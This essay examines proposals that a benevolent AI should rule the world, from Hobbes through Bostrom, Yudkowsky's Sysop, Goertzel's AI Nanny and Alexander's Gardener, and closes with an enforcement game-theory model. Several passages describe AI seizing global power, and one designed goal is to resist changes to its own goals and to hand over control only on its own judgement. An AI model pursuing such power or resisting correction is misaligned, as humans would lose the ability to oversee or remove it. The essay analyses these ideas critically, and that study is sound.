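# A benevolent AI sovereign as a remedy for war and collective-action failure

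## Hobbes's argument and what changes when the sovereign is an AI

Some writers argue that a superhuman, impartial AI with supreme power over the world could end the wars, arms races and failures of cooperation that human states have not. They adapt an argument by the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held in *Leviathan* (1651) that people can live in peace only under a ruler with absolute authority. The modern version extends his reasoning from one country to the whole world and makes the ruler an AI.

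An AI sovereign, or AI leviathan, is an AI system with final authority and enough force to impose its decisions on every person and state in its domain. It is benevolent if it aims at the good of its subjects. No such system exists. Proponents of the idea draw the parallel with Hobbes themselves. The newsletter essay *lev ai athan*, for instance, compares the sovereign's monopoly on violence to an AI's monopoly on "certain decisive capabilities".

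### Why Hobbes wanted a sovereign

Hobbes lived through the political breakdown that led to the English Civil War, and he wanted a form of government that would not collapse from within. He started by asking what life would be like with no government, a condition now usually called the state of nature.

Hobbes assumed, in the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, that people are roughly equal in power. Some are stronger or quicker than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in practical judgement, because it comes from experience, which everyone gains at the same rate. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want something they cannot both have, each has a fair chance of taking it by force,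 and the winner then faces the same threat from the next challenger.

Hobbes named three causes of quarrel. People fight out of competition, to take what others have; out of "diffidence", his word for distrust, to keep themselves safe; and out of glory, to punish signs of contempt. Distrust matters most to his argument. Even someone who wants only to be left alone has reason to strike first, because a neighbour may be planning to attack. Hobbes added that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, so a modest person who only defended himself would not last long. The argument therefore holds even if only a few people are aggressors, as long as others cannot reliably tell who they are.

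Hobbes counted as war any period in which people are known to be ready to fight and nobody has assurance to the contrary, even if no one is fighting. He compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. Farming, trade, building and science all suffer in such a period, because nobody can count on keeping what they produce. He reminded readers who thought this too gloomy that they locked their chests even at home, in a country with laws and armed officers. He conceded that the whole world had probably never been in this condition at once. His examples were civil wars, the peoples of America (about whom he knew less than he claimed), and kings, who keep their weapons pointed at one another across their frontiers.

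Hobbes thought that people can see by reason that they should seek peace. In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts* he argued that each person should give up the right to do whatever he thinks useful for his own survival, on condition that others do so too. But people can't simply agree to stop fighting, because where nothing compels the other side to keep its word, whoever keeps a bargain first "does but betray himself to his enemy". In *Of Other Laws of Nature* Hobbes said the remedy is a power able to threaten a punishment greater than the benefit people expect from breaking their agreements.

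In the same chapter, Hobbes imagined a "fool" who claims that breaking a promise is reasonable whenever it pays. He replied that nobody survives the state of nature without allies, and that a known promise-breaker can keep allies only if they make a mistake. This reply complicates his case for a sovereign because it relies on reputation instead. Hobbes confined it to cases where the other party has already performed, or where some power can force performance, so it does not contradict his earlier point about going first. But he granted that fear of losing allies can make people keep at least some agreements, and many later critics of his conclusion start from there.

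In *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes rejects three weaker arrangements before concluding that only a sovereign would work. A small defensive group fails because an enemy needs only a few extra men to gain the advantage, which invites attack. A large crowd fails if its members each follow their own judgement, because they get in one another's way and fight among themselves once no enemy is near. A common commander for a single war unites people only until the war ends. Hobbes also asks why humans cannot live together without government, as bees and ants do. Part of his answer is that a bee's private good is the same as the common good, whereas people compare themselves with each other, think themselves wiser than those in charge, and can persuade others that good is evil.

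The remaining option is for everyone to hand their power to one man or one assembly. Hobbes called the result a "mortal god". In *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution* he argued that its powers must stay together, because each is useless without the rest. A ruler who controls the courts cannot enforce their judgments if someone else commands the army, and cannot keep an army if someone else controls the money to pay it. He blamed the civil war on the belief that these powers were divided among the king, Lords and Commons. He also argued that the sovereign's power must be unlimited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy* reconstructs the reasoning as a regress. If the ruler's authority has limits, somebody must decide whether the ruler has overstepped them. If each subject decides, the old quarrels return. If a higher body decides, the same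 problem arises for that body unless its authority is unlimited, in which case it is the real sovereign.

### The dilemma in modern terms

Game theorists restate the problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. Two of Hobbes's neighbours deciding whether to disarm could be in this position. A neighbour who stays armed can take the other's harvest if the other disarms, and can protect his own if the other doesn't. So both stay armed, though both would prefer a peace in which neither had to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, one count found more than a thousand articles on the game from the 1960s and 1970s.

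The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest collective-action problem. Such problems can involve any number of parties, each of which does better by not contributing or not restraining itself, though all would be better off if everyone contributed or showed restraint. Fishing fleets that empty a shared sea are a standard example. The economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested people will not act for their common interest unless their group is quite small or "coercion or some other special device" makes them do so. Coercion is only one of these exceptions. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long 2019) sets Olson's passage beside Hobbes.

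Scholars dispute whether Hobbes was describing a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three possible readings, in which people in the state of nature are rational but trapped, as in the dilemma; shortsighted, and bad at weighing their own long-term interests; or peaceable, apart from some whose pride and envy overrule their judgement. The philosopher Brian Skyrms prefers to model the social contract as a stag hunt, in which cooperating is each player's best choice as long as the others cooperate too. According to Long, fear leads players to defect in both games, but greed does so only in the prisoner's dilemma.

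The diagnosis matters because each one calls for a different remedy. Shortsighted people might need only good advice, and frightened people might need only good evidence that others will cooperate. An enforcer with overwhelming force looks necessary mainly where people would still be tempted to cheat even with both. Hobbes's text supports more than one reading. He worried that the other side would not keep its part of an agreement, which is fear, but he also listed avarice and ambition among the passions that words alone cannot restrain.

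### What an AI ruler changes

An AI sovereign would change Hobbes's argument in more ways than its proponents tend to mention. The most basic change concerns his assumption that people are roughly equal in power. A human sovereign has little strength of his own and relies on what his subjects lend him, so Hobbes needed an agreement among the subjects to create him. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, he wrote that a man "of power irresistible" could have ruled and defended everyone at his own discretion, without any agreement. Hobbes reserved such power for God. A sufficiently superhuman AI might come close to it, and could then rule without anyone's consent, whether or not it had the right to.

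One of Hobbes's reassurances also fails if the ruler does not need its subjects. Hobbes knew the objection that people under unlimited power are at the mercy of the ruler's whims. He replied that the worst government is hardly noticeable next to the miseries of civil war, and that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, "in whose vigour consisteth their own strength and glory". A king with starving peasants has weak soldiers and an empty treasury. An AI that ran automated factories and weapons would face no such check. The modern argument therefore has to rely on the AI's benevolence for the minimum of decent treatment that Hobbes could get largely from the ruler's self-interest.

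Hobbes compared absolute rule with having no government, but the alternative to an AI sovereign is the present world of rival states, in which most people already have a government. He thought rivalry between kings far less miserable than anarchy between individuals, because kings protect their subjects' livelihoods. Defenders of an AI sovereign therefore cannot rely on the claim that almost any ruler is better than anarchy. They must show either that the AI would govern much better than existing states do, or that rivalry between those states has become far more dangerous than it was in 1651. The second claim is more plausible, given weapons that Hobbes could not have imagined.

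Hobbes rejected Aristotle's view that some people are by nature fit to command, partly because very few are "so foolish, that had not rather govern themselves than be governed by others". He didn't require Plato's philosopher-kings either. A sovereign had to understand the principles of justice, but could otherwise be an ordinary man or an ordinary assembly. The case for an AI sovereign combines Hobbes's argument that there must be one power with the much older idea that whoever holds it should have superior judgement.

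Hobbes's views on judges do give a reason to want an AI as sovereign, though. He held that nobody is a fit judge in his own cause, and that an arbitrator who stands to gain from one side's victory has in effect taken a bribe, so no one is obliged to trust him. Any human ruler of the world would come from some country and have friends. An AI need not have a homeland, a family or a fortune to protect, although its makers would have all three.

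### The argument in six premises

Stated in full, the modern argument runs as follows.

1. Without a common power over them, parties in conflict predictably fall into war, arms races and the ruin of shared resources.
2. An enforcer that reliably punishes defection prevents these outcomes.
3. Human rulers cannot do this worldwide, or would do it badly, because they are partial, ill-informed and corruptible.
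4. An AI could lack those faults.
5. An AI could gain the necessary power without causing the very disaster that its rule should prevent.
6. The gain outweighs the loss of self-rule and the risk of a mistake that nobody can reverse.

Premises 1 and 2 are close to Hobbes. The word "reliably" in premise 2 is demanding, because a punishment deters only if the enforcer can tell who has defected and can reach them. In Long's thesis, learning programs play a repeated game in a simulated state of nature. Long reports that they cooperated once he let them anticipate each other's learning and vote to establish a sovereign. But this sovereign acts by altering the programs' rewards. Real enforcers can't directly change what their subjects want, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well a sovereign would work among people or states.

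The conclusion needs all six premises. Premises 3 and 4 turn a case for world government into a case for rule by a machine. Someone who accepts the first two but doubts that human rulers are so flawed will support a world federation instead. The faults of human rulers in premise 3 are also distinct. Better information might cure ignorance but not partiality, and an impartial ruler could still want the wrong things for everyone. Premise 5 is about how an AI sovereign would gain power, so it could be false even if the AI would govern superbly once installed. Premise 6 is partly a value judgement, so two people could agree on every fact about war, enforcement and machines and still disagree about how much self-rule is worth giving up for peace.

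### Advisers, world governments and singletons

An AI adviser, however capable, is not a sovereign. Hobbes listed choosing counsellors among the sovereign's powers. If humans can overrule the AI when they disagree with it, they still govern. An adviser might provide knowledge they lack and suggest better treaties, but it could not punish anyone for breaking them.

A human world government that used AI to monitor treaties or run its courts would have the enforcement power that an adviser lacks, and people would still make the final decisions. It would also have the human failings described in premise 3. But Hobbes insisted that command of the armed forces alone makes its holder sovereign. By that standard, a world parliament that gave an AI irrevocable control of its weapons would make the AI sovereign, whatever the constitution said.

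The term "singleton" is broader than any of these. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could qualify, as could a moral code that everyone came to follow and enforce. An AI that ruled a single country would be sovereign there but would not be a singleton. Bostrom also imagined a singleton that would not resemble a bureaucracy, a machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and that people would hardly notice from day to day.

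According to Bostrom, all singletons could solve global coordination problems, including arms races that could end in extinction. He thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form, and said it could be good, bad or neutral. When a single state stagnates or turns cruel, its people can emigrate, its rivals may overtake it or intervene, and better-run countries can inspire reform. Bostrom's main worry about a bad singleton is that there would be nowhere to emigrate to and no rival to intervene. This worry doesn't arise in Hobbes, whose sovereigns always had neighbours.

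## Who has proposed an AI sovereign, and with what powers

Bostrom named four problems that a good singleton could solve and a world of independent powers might never solve. The first is arms races, which he noted are costly even when no war follows. The second is a race to settle space, in which rival colonists burn through resources that everyone could have shared. He relied on a model by the economist Robin Hanson for this point. The third is that one state, elite or individual might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. The fourth is that evolution might come to favour traits that nobody values, in which case a singleton could change which traits succeed.

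These tasks call for very different amounts of power. Inspectors backed by enough force could stop an arms race. Redirecting evolution would mean controlling who reproduces, or which new minds anyone may create. The barely noticeable machine that Bostrom imagined could plausibly stop an arms race but could hardly redirect evolution. On inequality, Bostrom acknowledged that a group with a decisive lead might itself become the singleton. He answered that a singleton created before anyone had such a lead could share the benefits more fairly.

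Bostrom analysed the idea but did not campaign for it. He warned that with a bad singleton, "all the eggs are in one basket". With good enough surveillance and mind control, such a ruler could prevent every internal challenge and last for ever. He suggested that a good singleton might reduce this danger by deliberately preserving a variety of societies within it, although this safeguard would last only as long as the singleton chose to keep it.

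### The Sysop

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already described a ruling AI in much more detail. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, expected a superintelligent AI to become the operating system of the Solar System, and later of all the space that humans occupy. He called it the Sysop, short for "system operator", the person who runs a computer network. It would be "Friendly", his term for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them.

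Yudkowsky reached the idea through Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in self-governing communities called polises. Everyone is free, immortal and rich, and the polises are at peace. Yudkowsky doubted that freedom and wealth would be enough, because a single aggressor can start a war. If weapons were stronger than defences, one aggressive polis could destroy the others. Stronger defences would keep the polises safe from each other, but would also prevent anyone from rescuing the inhabitants of a polis whose rulers tortured them. He compared letting each new AI found its own polis to turning over cards in a deck, where the ace of spades eventually comes up.

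Hobbes had similarly argued that a few aggressors are enough to make everyone unsafe. But a community can torture its own inhabitants without threatening its neighbours, so a ruler whose only job was to keep the peace between communities could leave it alone. The Sysop would intervene, because its mandate is to protect each person from everyone else, including the rulers of their own community.

Yudkowsky sketched how this rule might begin. The AI would develop nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules), make itself more powerful, and spread its machines across the Earth. It would then let every living person choose between becoming software, with an equal share of the Solar System, and staying behind. Those who stayed would still have a Sysop, though he hoped an unobtrusive one, to make sure that nobody set up a private hell. It could become invisible to people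 who disliked interference. People could do whatever they wanted with the matter they controlled, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house would get an "illegal operation" error.

Even an invisible Sysop would have to settle questions about property and reproduction that governments settle now. Yudkowsky saw that people living as software might copy themselves until each copy had almost nothing. He suggested a fairly strict law under which nobody could create a new citizen without giving that citizen enough resources to live on.

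Yudkowsky wrote that the AI, not its programmers, would decide whether to have a Sysop, by working out whether one was the best way to help people. Nobody would vote on any of this. The AI might leave many civilisations independent if it concluded that no single entity deserves such trust, or that people who hate Sysops would suffer more under one than the victims of cruel polises would suffer without one. Yudkowsky regarded all such objections as factual statements. Some are, but he included the claim that imposing any one moral rule on everybody is morally unacceptable, and it is hard to see what fact could settle that.

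In March 2001, Jim Fehlinger asked on a mailing list what would happen if the Sysop went wrong after an immense stretch of time. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, replied that if the arrangement broke down badly enough, the AI would stop being a Sysop and people could leave. The Sysop would therefore have no fixed term and would rule for as long as it judged that it should. Fehlinger also asked whether its subjects could unanimously decide to get rid of it, a question Yudkowsky quoted but did not answer.

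Another mailing-list post, *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, blames people's unease about the Sysop on instinct. It says they imagine a mind in charge as a tribal chief who will boss them around, but would feel safe if impersonal physical rules gave them the same protection. It argues that a superintelligence with no wish to interfere can be as solid a safeguard as a physical impossibility. That may be true if its motives are what people think they are, but unlike the laws of physics, those motives depend on a programmer having got them right.

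### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that such an AI's aims should start from what humanity would want under better conditions. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. His "volition" is for box B, which he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would extrapolate everyone's volition by predicting what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agree, or "cohere".

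In Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, settled preference among 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one among 60%. He also wanted preventing something to require much less agreement than bringing it about. He reasoned that predictions about people's distant future selves are uncertain, and that acting on a warning from such a self is safer than acting on an instruction nobody alive can understand. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down.

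Coherent Extrapolated Volition describes only a starting procedure. Humanity's extrapolated wishes might lead to a superintelligence, a constitution, a legislature or something else. If those wishes were against the whole project, the AI would replace itself or shut down. The proposal could therefore produce an AI sovereign, though it doesn't quite propose one, and an AI would need something like a sovereign's power to put the result into effect. If people did want to live under an AI sovereign, Yudkowsky favoured a small set of background rules that anyone could learn over an AI that managed the details of their lives.

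He had political reasons for consulting everyone. Programmers, he argued, deserve no more say than anybody else. An AI that served one group would also give other groups a motive to fight over its design, which is the kind of conflict an AI sovereign should end. As a test, he asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would tell them to look beyond their present convictions and include the whole world, and he thought he should follow the same advice.

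Yudkowsky considered giving each person's wishes a separate sphere, but rejected this as a starting point because separate individual procedures would leave no way to agree on redesigning the system that divided them. Any mistake the programmers made about who counts as an individual, or how individuals may affect one another, would be permanent. Starting with a collective procedure would still allow a later split into individual ones.

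One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. People would be in charge only in an unusual sense, because their present decisions would count for something but could be outweighed by a prediction that they would later be horrified. He expected direct voting to take over gradually, as people became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. The AI would presumably judge when they had. Yudkowsky knew that this reasoning works badly when humans use it, and wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests. He thought that different precautions apply to a machine. He considered a human check called a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no, but he was unsure whether the scheme needed one.

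He also treated the whole plan as provisional, remarking in the essay that it had gone out of date within two days and that he might scrap it the following year. If extrapolation failed, he was still prepared to consider handing humanity's future to a humane "external god", because he thought this was better than being dead.

### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought that nobody had any idea how to build the Friendly AI that Yudkowsky wanted. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a less ambitious machine to keep order in the meantime. It would hold off the Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than humans transform the world, until people had worked out how to make it go well. He argued from five premises:

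1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and prevent disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would probably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technologies is undesirable.

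Goertzel considered the first four premises likely but not certain, and the fifth a value judgement. He concluded that trying to build a Nanny is probably a good idea. The premises do not quite support this conclusion, because none of them is about how the danger from the Nanny compares with the dangers it would prevent. Goertzel acknowledged this gap, saying that the real question was whether the project was better than the alternatives. He had little answer to the worst case, writing only "Oops" about a scenario in which someone finds a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny has taken over and the mistake cannot be undone.

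The Nanny would be only mildly superhuman, by which Goertzel meant roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, command a huge number of robots, and be able to reach into factories, buildings and self-driving cars. Its designers would give it instructions to:

- resist changing its built-in goals;
- resist rapid changes to its own intelligence;
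- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of useful goods;
- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
- avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it is misinterpreting its goals.

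Much of this goes beyond protecting people from dangerous inventions. Abolishing disease and scarcity would put the AI in charge of medicine and a large part of the economy, and many technologies could interfere with such broad aims. The majority test applies only to particular actions and relies on the AI's own prediction of what people would think. Nothing on the list lets people vote the Nanny out. Goertzel chose the metaphor because a nanny looks after children until they grow up, but this one would hand control to another AI instead of returning it to people. They would have had two centuries to think about what sort of AI that should be.

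The 200-year term is also flexible. Goertzel called the number somewhat arbitrary and said that if the hard problems were still unsolved, people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, added a version that would delay the Singularity forever. This conflicts with his fifth premise of the year before, but he was now discussing reasons why a Singularity might never happen, and a permanent Nanny is one of them whether or not it is desirable.

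Goertzel agreed with critics who called his idea odious. He compared it with government, which he also considered odious but necessary, and asked anyone with a less odious but realistic alternative to propose it. He did not expect power to corrupt the AI because he attributed corruption to human psychology.

### Cheap weapons and ruinous competition

*Superintelligence and the future of governance* (Torres, 2019) relies mainly on Goertzel's second premise. Torres argued that technologies with both peaceful and destructive uses are giving people outside government unprecedented offensive capabilities. Some scholars had proposed that states respond by becoming a little less liberal and watching their citizens on a large scale. Torres objected that the same technologies are undermining states' ability to enforce the law at all, and concluded that the only plausible escape is a "supersingleton",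 a friendly superintelligence that governs on the basis of a "post-singularity social contract".

Torres's argument is the closest of these to Hobbes's, and the two share more than a social contract. Hobbes began from the rough equality of power between people, which hardly matters to the survival of a modern state because the state is so much stronger than any citizen. It would matter again if one person could engineer a plague, since the state would be as exposed as everyone else. How close the world is to that point depends on how hard such weapons are to make and how well defences keep up. To show that a superintelligence is the only way out, Torres's argument requires that defences would fail under every human institution and that someone would succeed in making the superintelligence friendly. Torres recognised the second requirement and presented the argument as a new reason to prioritise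 the "control problem", the task of ensuring that an AI more intelligent than humans improves their lives.

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) blamed competition itself, which he personified as the god Moloch. He argued that when people compete for one thing, whoever sacrifices something else to get more of it pulls ahead, and the rest have to copy them or lose. For example, a firm that pays to clean up its waste can lose customers to one that dumps its own in a river. In the long run, competitors may sacrifice everything they value. Alexander thought spare resources and physical limits had slowed this process so far, but that new technology would remove those obstacles.

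Alexander's remedy was a "Gardener", a ruler over the entire universe that optimises for human values. Ruling one country would not be enough, because a society that gave up competing would lose to foreign rivals that hadn't. He wanted the role to go to humans, or to something that respects them or at least gets along with them, and he thought superintelligence made this achievable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discusses the essay in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, notes that Alexander was openly torn, writing that perfect coordination from above risks a tyrant like Stalin, while complete freedom from central authority leaves people stuck in every competitive trap. In Carlsmith's reading, Alexander ended up choosing a singleton and accepting a substantial risk of such a tyrant. Critics dispute his diagnosis. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that he assumes too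 much selfishness, and *Earth: A Status Report* defends competition at the largest scales as the only robust cure so far for systems that rot.

### Limited and unlimited mandates

The proposals differ in what the AI may do, how long it rules, how far its authority reaches and whose agreement it needs.

| Proposal | Mandate | Duration | Scope | Source of consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's discreet machine singleton | Security and perhaps a few other basic tasks | Possibly permanent | All of humanity, including space colonies within reach | Left open; its inhabitants could set its goals |
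| Yudkowsky's Sysop | Prevent aggression and abuse; allocate resources | As long as the AI thinks it useful | The Solar System, later all human space | None; the AI decides whether to rule |
| Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition | Whatever people's extrapolated wishes agree on | Until those wishes favour something else | All of humanity | Predicted agreement among people now alive |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Restrain dangerous technology; end disease, involuntary death and scarcity | 200 years, with possible renewal | The whole world | Agreement among powerful governments, or none |
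| Alexander's Gardener | Optimise for human values | No limit | The universe | None described |
| Torres's supersingleton | Protect people from individuals and groups with highly destructive technology | – | The whole world | A "post-singularity social contract" |

The Gardener's mandate is the widest. Almost everything people do bears on some human value, so an AI that optimises for human values has no obvious limit on what it does. It also needs the right list of values. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger of an incomplete list with *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from harm and distress but disregard their liberty. Two readers who commented on Goertzel's article thought of the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), another story in which machines do some of what their makers asked. In it, an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart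 and imposes peace by threatening to launch nuclear missiles.

If the designers have misunderstood what people value, an AI with a narrow mandate to guard a few rules will probably do less damage than one that rearranges everything. But the mandate is hard to keep narrow once the AI is stronger than everyone else. Hobbes argued that a limited ruler needs a judge above it, and that the judge then becomes the real sovereign. Goertzel tried to avoid this by putting the limits into the ruler's own goals, an option Hobbes did not have, so that no outside judge has to enforce them. The AI still has to interpret those limits, though, and Goertzel admitted that the Nanny might misread even the instruction to consider whether it was misreading its instructions.

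An AI leviathan could have an even narrower mandate and only stop others from building advanced AI, leaving everything else to governments. It might enforce a ban that rival states could not enforce on each other, and it would leave people free to decide later what to do with the technology. It would not stop states from fighting with the weapons they already have, so it offers much less than Hobbes's peace.

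An AI with a narrow mandate would not need much less power than one with a broad mandate. Carlsmith raises this problem about a later idea of Yudkowsky's, the "pivotal act", in which someone uses AI to prevent everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, which he doesn't advocate and offers only as a rough indication of how much power the task would take. Carlsmith asks what else anyone with that much power could do. An AI able to find and destroy every advanced chip on Earth, against the wishes of the governments that own them, could probably destroy their weapons as well. A narrow mandate would restrict how the AI used its power, but only the AI's own goals would enforce the restriction. A 200-year term has the same weakness, since nobody could make the AI leave when the time was up.

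### Changes of mind

Yudkowsky has moved furthest from his early view, and by 2025 he was calling for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. A blog post, *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), describes his first public talk, at a Foresight Institute conference around 2001, where he told an audience of five that humanity should build a Sysop with absolute control. This recollection, from more than twenty years later, differs in one respect from what he wrote in 2001, when he insisted that the Sysop was his prediction of what a Friendly AI would choose and that nobody should program it in.

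The change has more to do with whether anyone can build a benevolent AI than with whether it should rule. On Carlsmith's reading, Yudkowsky expects most sufficiently intelligent minds to seek power by default, and thinks humans are not on track to learn how to create one that would use power well. His objection is to the AI's values rather than to its seeking power. He has not given up on central enforcement either, since a worldwide ban on superintelligence would also have to be enforced against states that wanted to cheat, though by humans rather than an AI.

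Carlsmith does not advocate an AI sovereign. He shares much of Yudkowsky's worry about AI, but he thinks traditions such as pluralism, individual rights, and checks and balances contain hard-won lessons about people who try to control everything. He argues that anyone who pictures the world as a set of rational agents competing for resources can easily miss those lessons.

More casual support for an AI ruler has continued to appear. In 2026 a commenter under Manny's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against superintelligence, offered initial guesses about what a much-improved ChatGPT would do if it took over running the world. It would immediately deactivate all nuclear weapons, use cyberdefence to make conventional war much harder to wage, and set up a "truly democratic" system in which it talked directly with the whole population. These guesses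 depend on the AI having good intentions, which Yudkowsky and Soares argue nobody knows how to ensure.

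## How an enforcer solves collective-action problems, and how well informed it must be

The second premise of the modern argument requires an enforcer that reliably punishes defection. How reliable the enforcer must be depends on how much people gain by defecting and how heavily it can punish them. A game with two herders is enough to work this out.

The game comes from *Reflections on the commons*, the first chapter of political economist Elinor Ostrom's book *Governing the Commons* (1990). She named it after Garrett Hardin, who argued in 1968 that herders who share an open pasture will ruin it, because each keeps the whole profit from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage. A decade later Hardin concluded that people in a crowded world must answer to "a coercive force outside their individual psyches, a 'Leviathan'". Ostrom did not think this was the only remedy, and she used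 the game to show how much a Leviathan would have to know.

### The herders and a perfect enforcer

Two herders share a meadow that can feed a certain number of animals for a season. Each can graze half that number, or overgraze by putting out as many animals as he thinks he can sell at a profit. If both keep to half, each makes 10 units of profit. If both overgraze, each makes nothing. If only one overgrazes, he makes 11 and the other loses 1.

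A herder gains one unit by overgrazing, whatever his neighbour does. He makes 11 instead of 10 if his neighbour holds back, and 0 instead of −1 if his neighbour overgrazes too. So both overgraze and end up with nothing, although each could have had 10 if both had held back. Promises don't help, because each herder would still gain a unit by breaking his promise.

Now suppose an enforcer never makes a mistake and imposes a fine of 2 units on every herder who overgrazes. Overgrazing now yields 9 next to a restrained neighbour and −2 next to one who overgrazes, while restraint still yields 10 and −1. Both herders therefore restrain themselves, and the enforcer never collects a fine. Any fine above 1 would work if it were certain, because it only has to exceed the one unit a herder gains by overgrazing.

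Advocates of central control usually have this picture in mind. Ostrom pointed out that it assumes an enforcer who knows how many animals the meadow can feed, sees everything the herders do and costs nothing to run.

### An enforcer that makes mistakes

Suppose instead that the enforcer can't always tell who has overgrazed. It fines a herder who overgrazed with probability y and an innocent one with probability x, and the fine is F. On average, an overgrazer pays yF and an innocent herder pays xF. Overgrazing therefore brings in one extra unit of profit but adds F(y − x) to the fines a herder should expect. Restraint is the better choice when

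F(y − x) > 1.

The condition is the same whatever the neighbour does, because the temptation is one unit either way.

In Ostrom's example, the fine is 2, and the enforcer fines a herder who overgrazes with probability y = 0.7 and one who doesn't with probability x = 0.3. Overgrazing therefore adds only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to a herder's expected fines, which is less than he gains by it. Both herders overgraze, make no profit, and pay an average of 1.4 each in fines, which leaves them worse off than they would be with no enforcer.

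| Enforcement | Herder's choice | Payoff if the other restrains himself | Payoff if the other overgrazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restraint | 10 | −1 |
| None | Overgrazing | 11 | 0 |
| Certain fine of 2 | Restraint | 10 | −1 |
| Certain fine of 2 | Overgrazing | 9 | −2 |
| Fine of 2, right 70% of the time | Restraint | 9.4 | −1.6 |
| Fine of 2, right 70% of the time | Overgrazing | 9.6 | −1.4 |

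With a fine of 2, the chance of fining an overgrazer (y) must exceed the chance of fining an innocent herder (x) by more than 0.5, so an enforcer that is equally good at recognising guilt and innocence must be right more than 75% of the time. Ostrom states the condition more generally in a note, where the two error rates must add up to less than 0.5. An enforcer that never fined an innocent herder could therefore miss almost half of the overgrazers and still succeed.

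Fining the innocent makes people less law-abiding because a herder who will probably be fined whatever he does has little to gain by behaving well. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, derived the same result for law enforcement in general. In their model a person breaks the law if his gain exceeds (1 − a − c) × p × F, where p is the chance that the authorities detect him, a is the chance that they then wrongly clear a guilty person, and c is the chance that they wrongly convict an innocent one. In the herder game the gain is 1, and (1 − a − c) × p equals y − x. Both kinds of error weaken deterrence equally in this model, but Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) showed that punishing the innocent weakens it more than clearing the guilty if people dislike risk or losses. Punishing the innocent also did more damage in their experiments, in which participants could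 steal from one another.

### Heavier fines in place of accuracy

Since F multiplies y − x, a heavier fine can make up for poor information. At 70% accuracy, any fine above 2.5 works. With a fine of 3, a herder with a restrained neighbour makes an average of 9.1 by holding back and 8.9 by overgrazing. But once the fine has stopped the overgrazing, only innocent herders are left to pay it, and each loses F times x, or 0.9, on average.

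The table gives the smallest fine that works for each level of accuracy, assuming the enforcer is equally good at recognising guilt and innocence.

| How often the enforcer is right | The fine must exceed | Innocent herders who pay it | Average loss to an innocent herder at that fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 40% | 2 |
| 70% | 2.5 | 30% | 0.75 |
| 75% | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1.25 | 10% | 0.125 |
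| 99% | 1.02 | 1% | 0.01 |

Even an enforcer that is right only 60% of the time leaves the herders with an average of about 8 units each, compared with nothing without it. Wrongful fines use up the whole gain from cooperation only when accuracy falls to about 52%. On these numbers, a crude enforcer with heavy penalties is well worth having if only averages matter. But it also causes a good deal of injustice, since at 60% accuracy two in five innocent herders lose more than 5 units each season.

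Penalties can't rise without limit either. Polinsky and Shavell note that a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns. If each herder owned only 2 units, no enforcer with 75% accuracy or less could make them cooperate. Polinsky and Shavell also argue that if people dislike risk, the chance of a wrongful conviction can justify much lower fines, because a heavy fine exposes law-abiding people to the risk of a large loss, and they often far outnumber offenders.

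A benevolent but fallible AI would also have to keep punishing people it believed to be innocent. Once its fines had deterred all overgrazing, everyone it accused would be innocent, and an enforcer that understood the game would know this. But if it waived the fines out of pity, overgrazing would become profitable again.

### What superhuman information would buy

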